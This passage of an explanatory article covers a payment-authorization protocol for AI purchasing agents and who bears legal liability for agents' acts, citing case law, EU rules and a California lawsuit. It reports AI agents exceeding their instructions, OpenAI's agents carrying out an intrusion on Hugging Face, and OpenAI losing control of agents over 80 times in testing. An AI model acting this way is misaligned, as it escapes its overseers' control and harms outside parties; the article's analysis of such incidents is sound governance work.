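| $c_8$: Any required person has approved | A first payment to a new seller without approval |
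| $c_9$: The payment's fingerprint matches | A change to the seller's bank account after approval |
| $c_{10}$: The one-time credential is valid and unused | A second payment for the same order |

Ordinary access tokens don't combine all these checks at the time of payment. The design also keeps payment credentials away from the language model, as a credential proxy does.

An order can meet every condition and still be bad, for example if a supplier's false claims persuaded the agent to choose poor laptops. Blackburn and colleagues don't want a person to check every payment, because that would defeat the purpose of delegating.

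The protocol suits payments because each one has a definite recipient and amount. The exact action is harder to define when an agent reads 200 documents and summarises them for someone else. Checking every step so closely could also be slow and costly. Executives of the company that sells the technology wrote the paper, which illustrates the design with a scenario but has no section of test results.

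Supporters of existing standards could also reply that much of this is already possible. Rich Authorization Requests can describe an exact purchase, DPoP can tie a token to a key, and an enforcement point can check each order. Blackburn and colleagues mainly add a way for a bank or seller outside the company to verify the result. The six agencies already recommend checking each action against central rules, so there is less dispute about the need for such checks than about who should be able to verify them.

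### Who answers for an agent's act

Suppose the purchasing agent runs on another company's model and relies on a third company's credit agent. The credit agent gives a dishonest seller a good rating, and the laptops never arrive. A complete delegation record could show which agent did what, but it wouldn't determine which company has to pay.

The company that deployed the purchasing agent is the most obvious party to hold responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v Workday*, a US court the same year allowed a claim that a company selling AI screening software had acted as the employer's agent, without deciding whether the company was liable. A supplier may therefore be responsible alongside the company that uses its product.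 Neither case involved a chain of AI agents.

An agent's unpredictability may not be much of a defence against a negligence claim. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that negligence depends on whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. Reports of agents exceeding their instructions make that kind of harm easier to foresee. The paper applies the same reasoning to directors who don't know their staff are using agents, because directors have a duty to inform themselves. It relies heavily on Australian and British law, so courts elsewhere may reach different results.

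European law also addresses some of these questions. The EU's new product liability directive makes a product's ability to keep learning after sale a factor in deciding whether it is defective. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse.

*Strict liability* would make companies pay for harm even if they had been careful, and whether they should face it is unsettled. It would help victims, who wouldn't have to prove what went wrong inside a company they can't inspect. *Law at the Speed of AI* objects that companies would have no practical way to manage or insure the risk without better systems for tracing responsibility. The paper also proposes such a system, which is a reason to treat its objection with some caution. Under strict liability, a victim would still have to establish whose agent caused the harm. When Hugging Face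 disclosed the July 2026 intrusion, OpenAI had not yet discovered that its own agents were responsible.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI may clarify part of the law. The state filed it on 16 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The complaint accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices, including misleading statements about safety, and of creating a public nuisance by testing agents unsafely. It states that OpenAI told the attorney general it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This figure counts incidents OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

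California wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the return of any improper gains, and penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. OpenAI told NPR that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK reported on them.

A ruling might establish how carefully a developer has to contain agents during tests, but probably not how to divide responsibility among a buyer, a model supplier and the operator of an outside agent. OpenAI built, ran and tested the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the case mostly doesn't raise the question of dividing responsibility.

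Until the law is clearer, companies that work together can settle some of these questions by contract. The buyer and the credit agent's operator could agree on who pays for a false rating, what records each must keep, and how quickly each must report a stolen credential. Such a contract wouldn't limit the rights of an outsider whose systems the agents damage, and it isn't much help when the buyer has only just found the agent.
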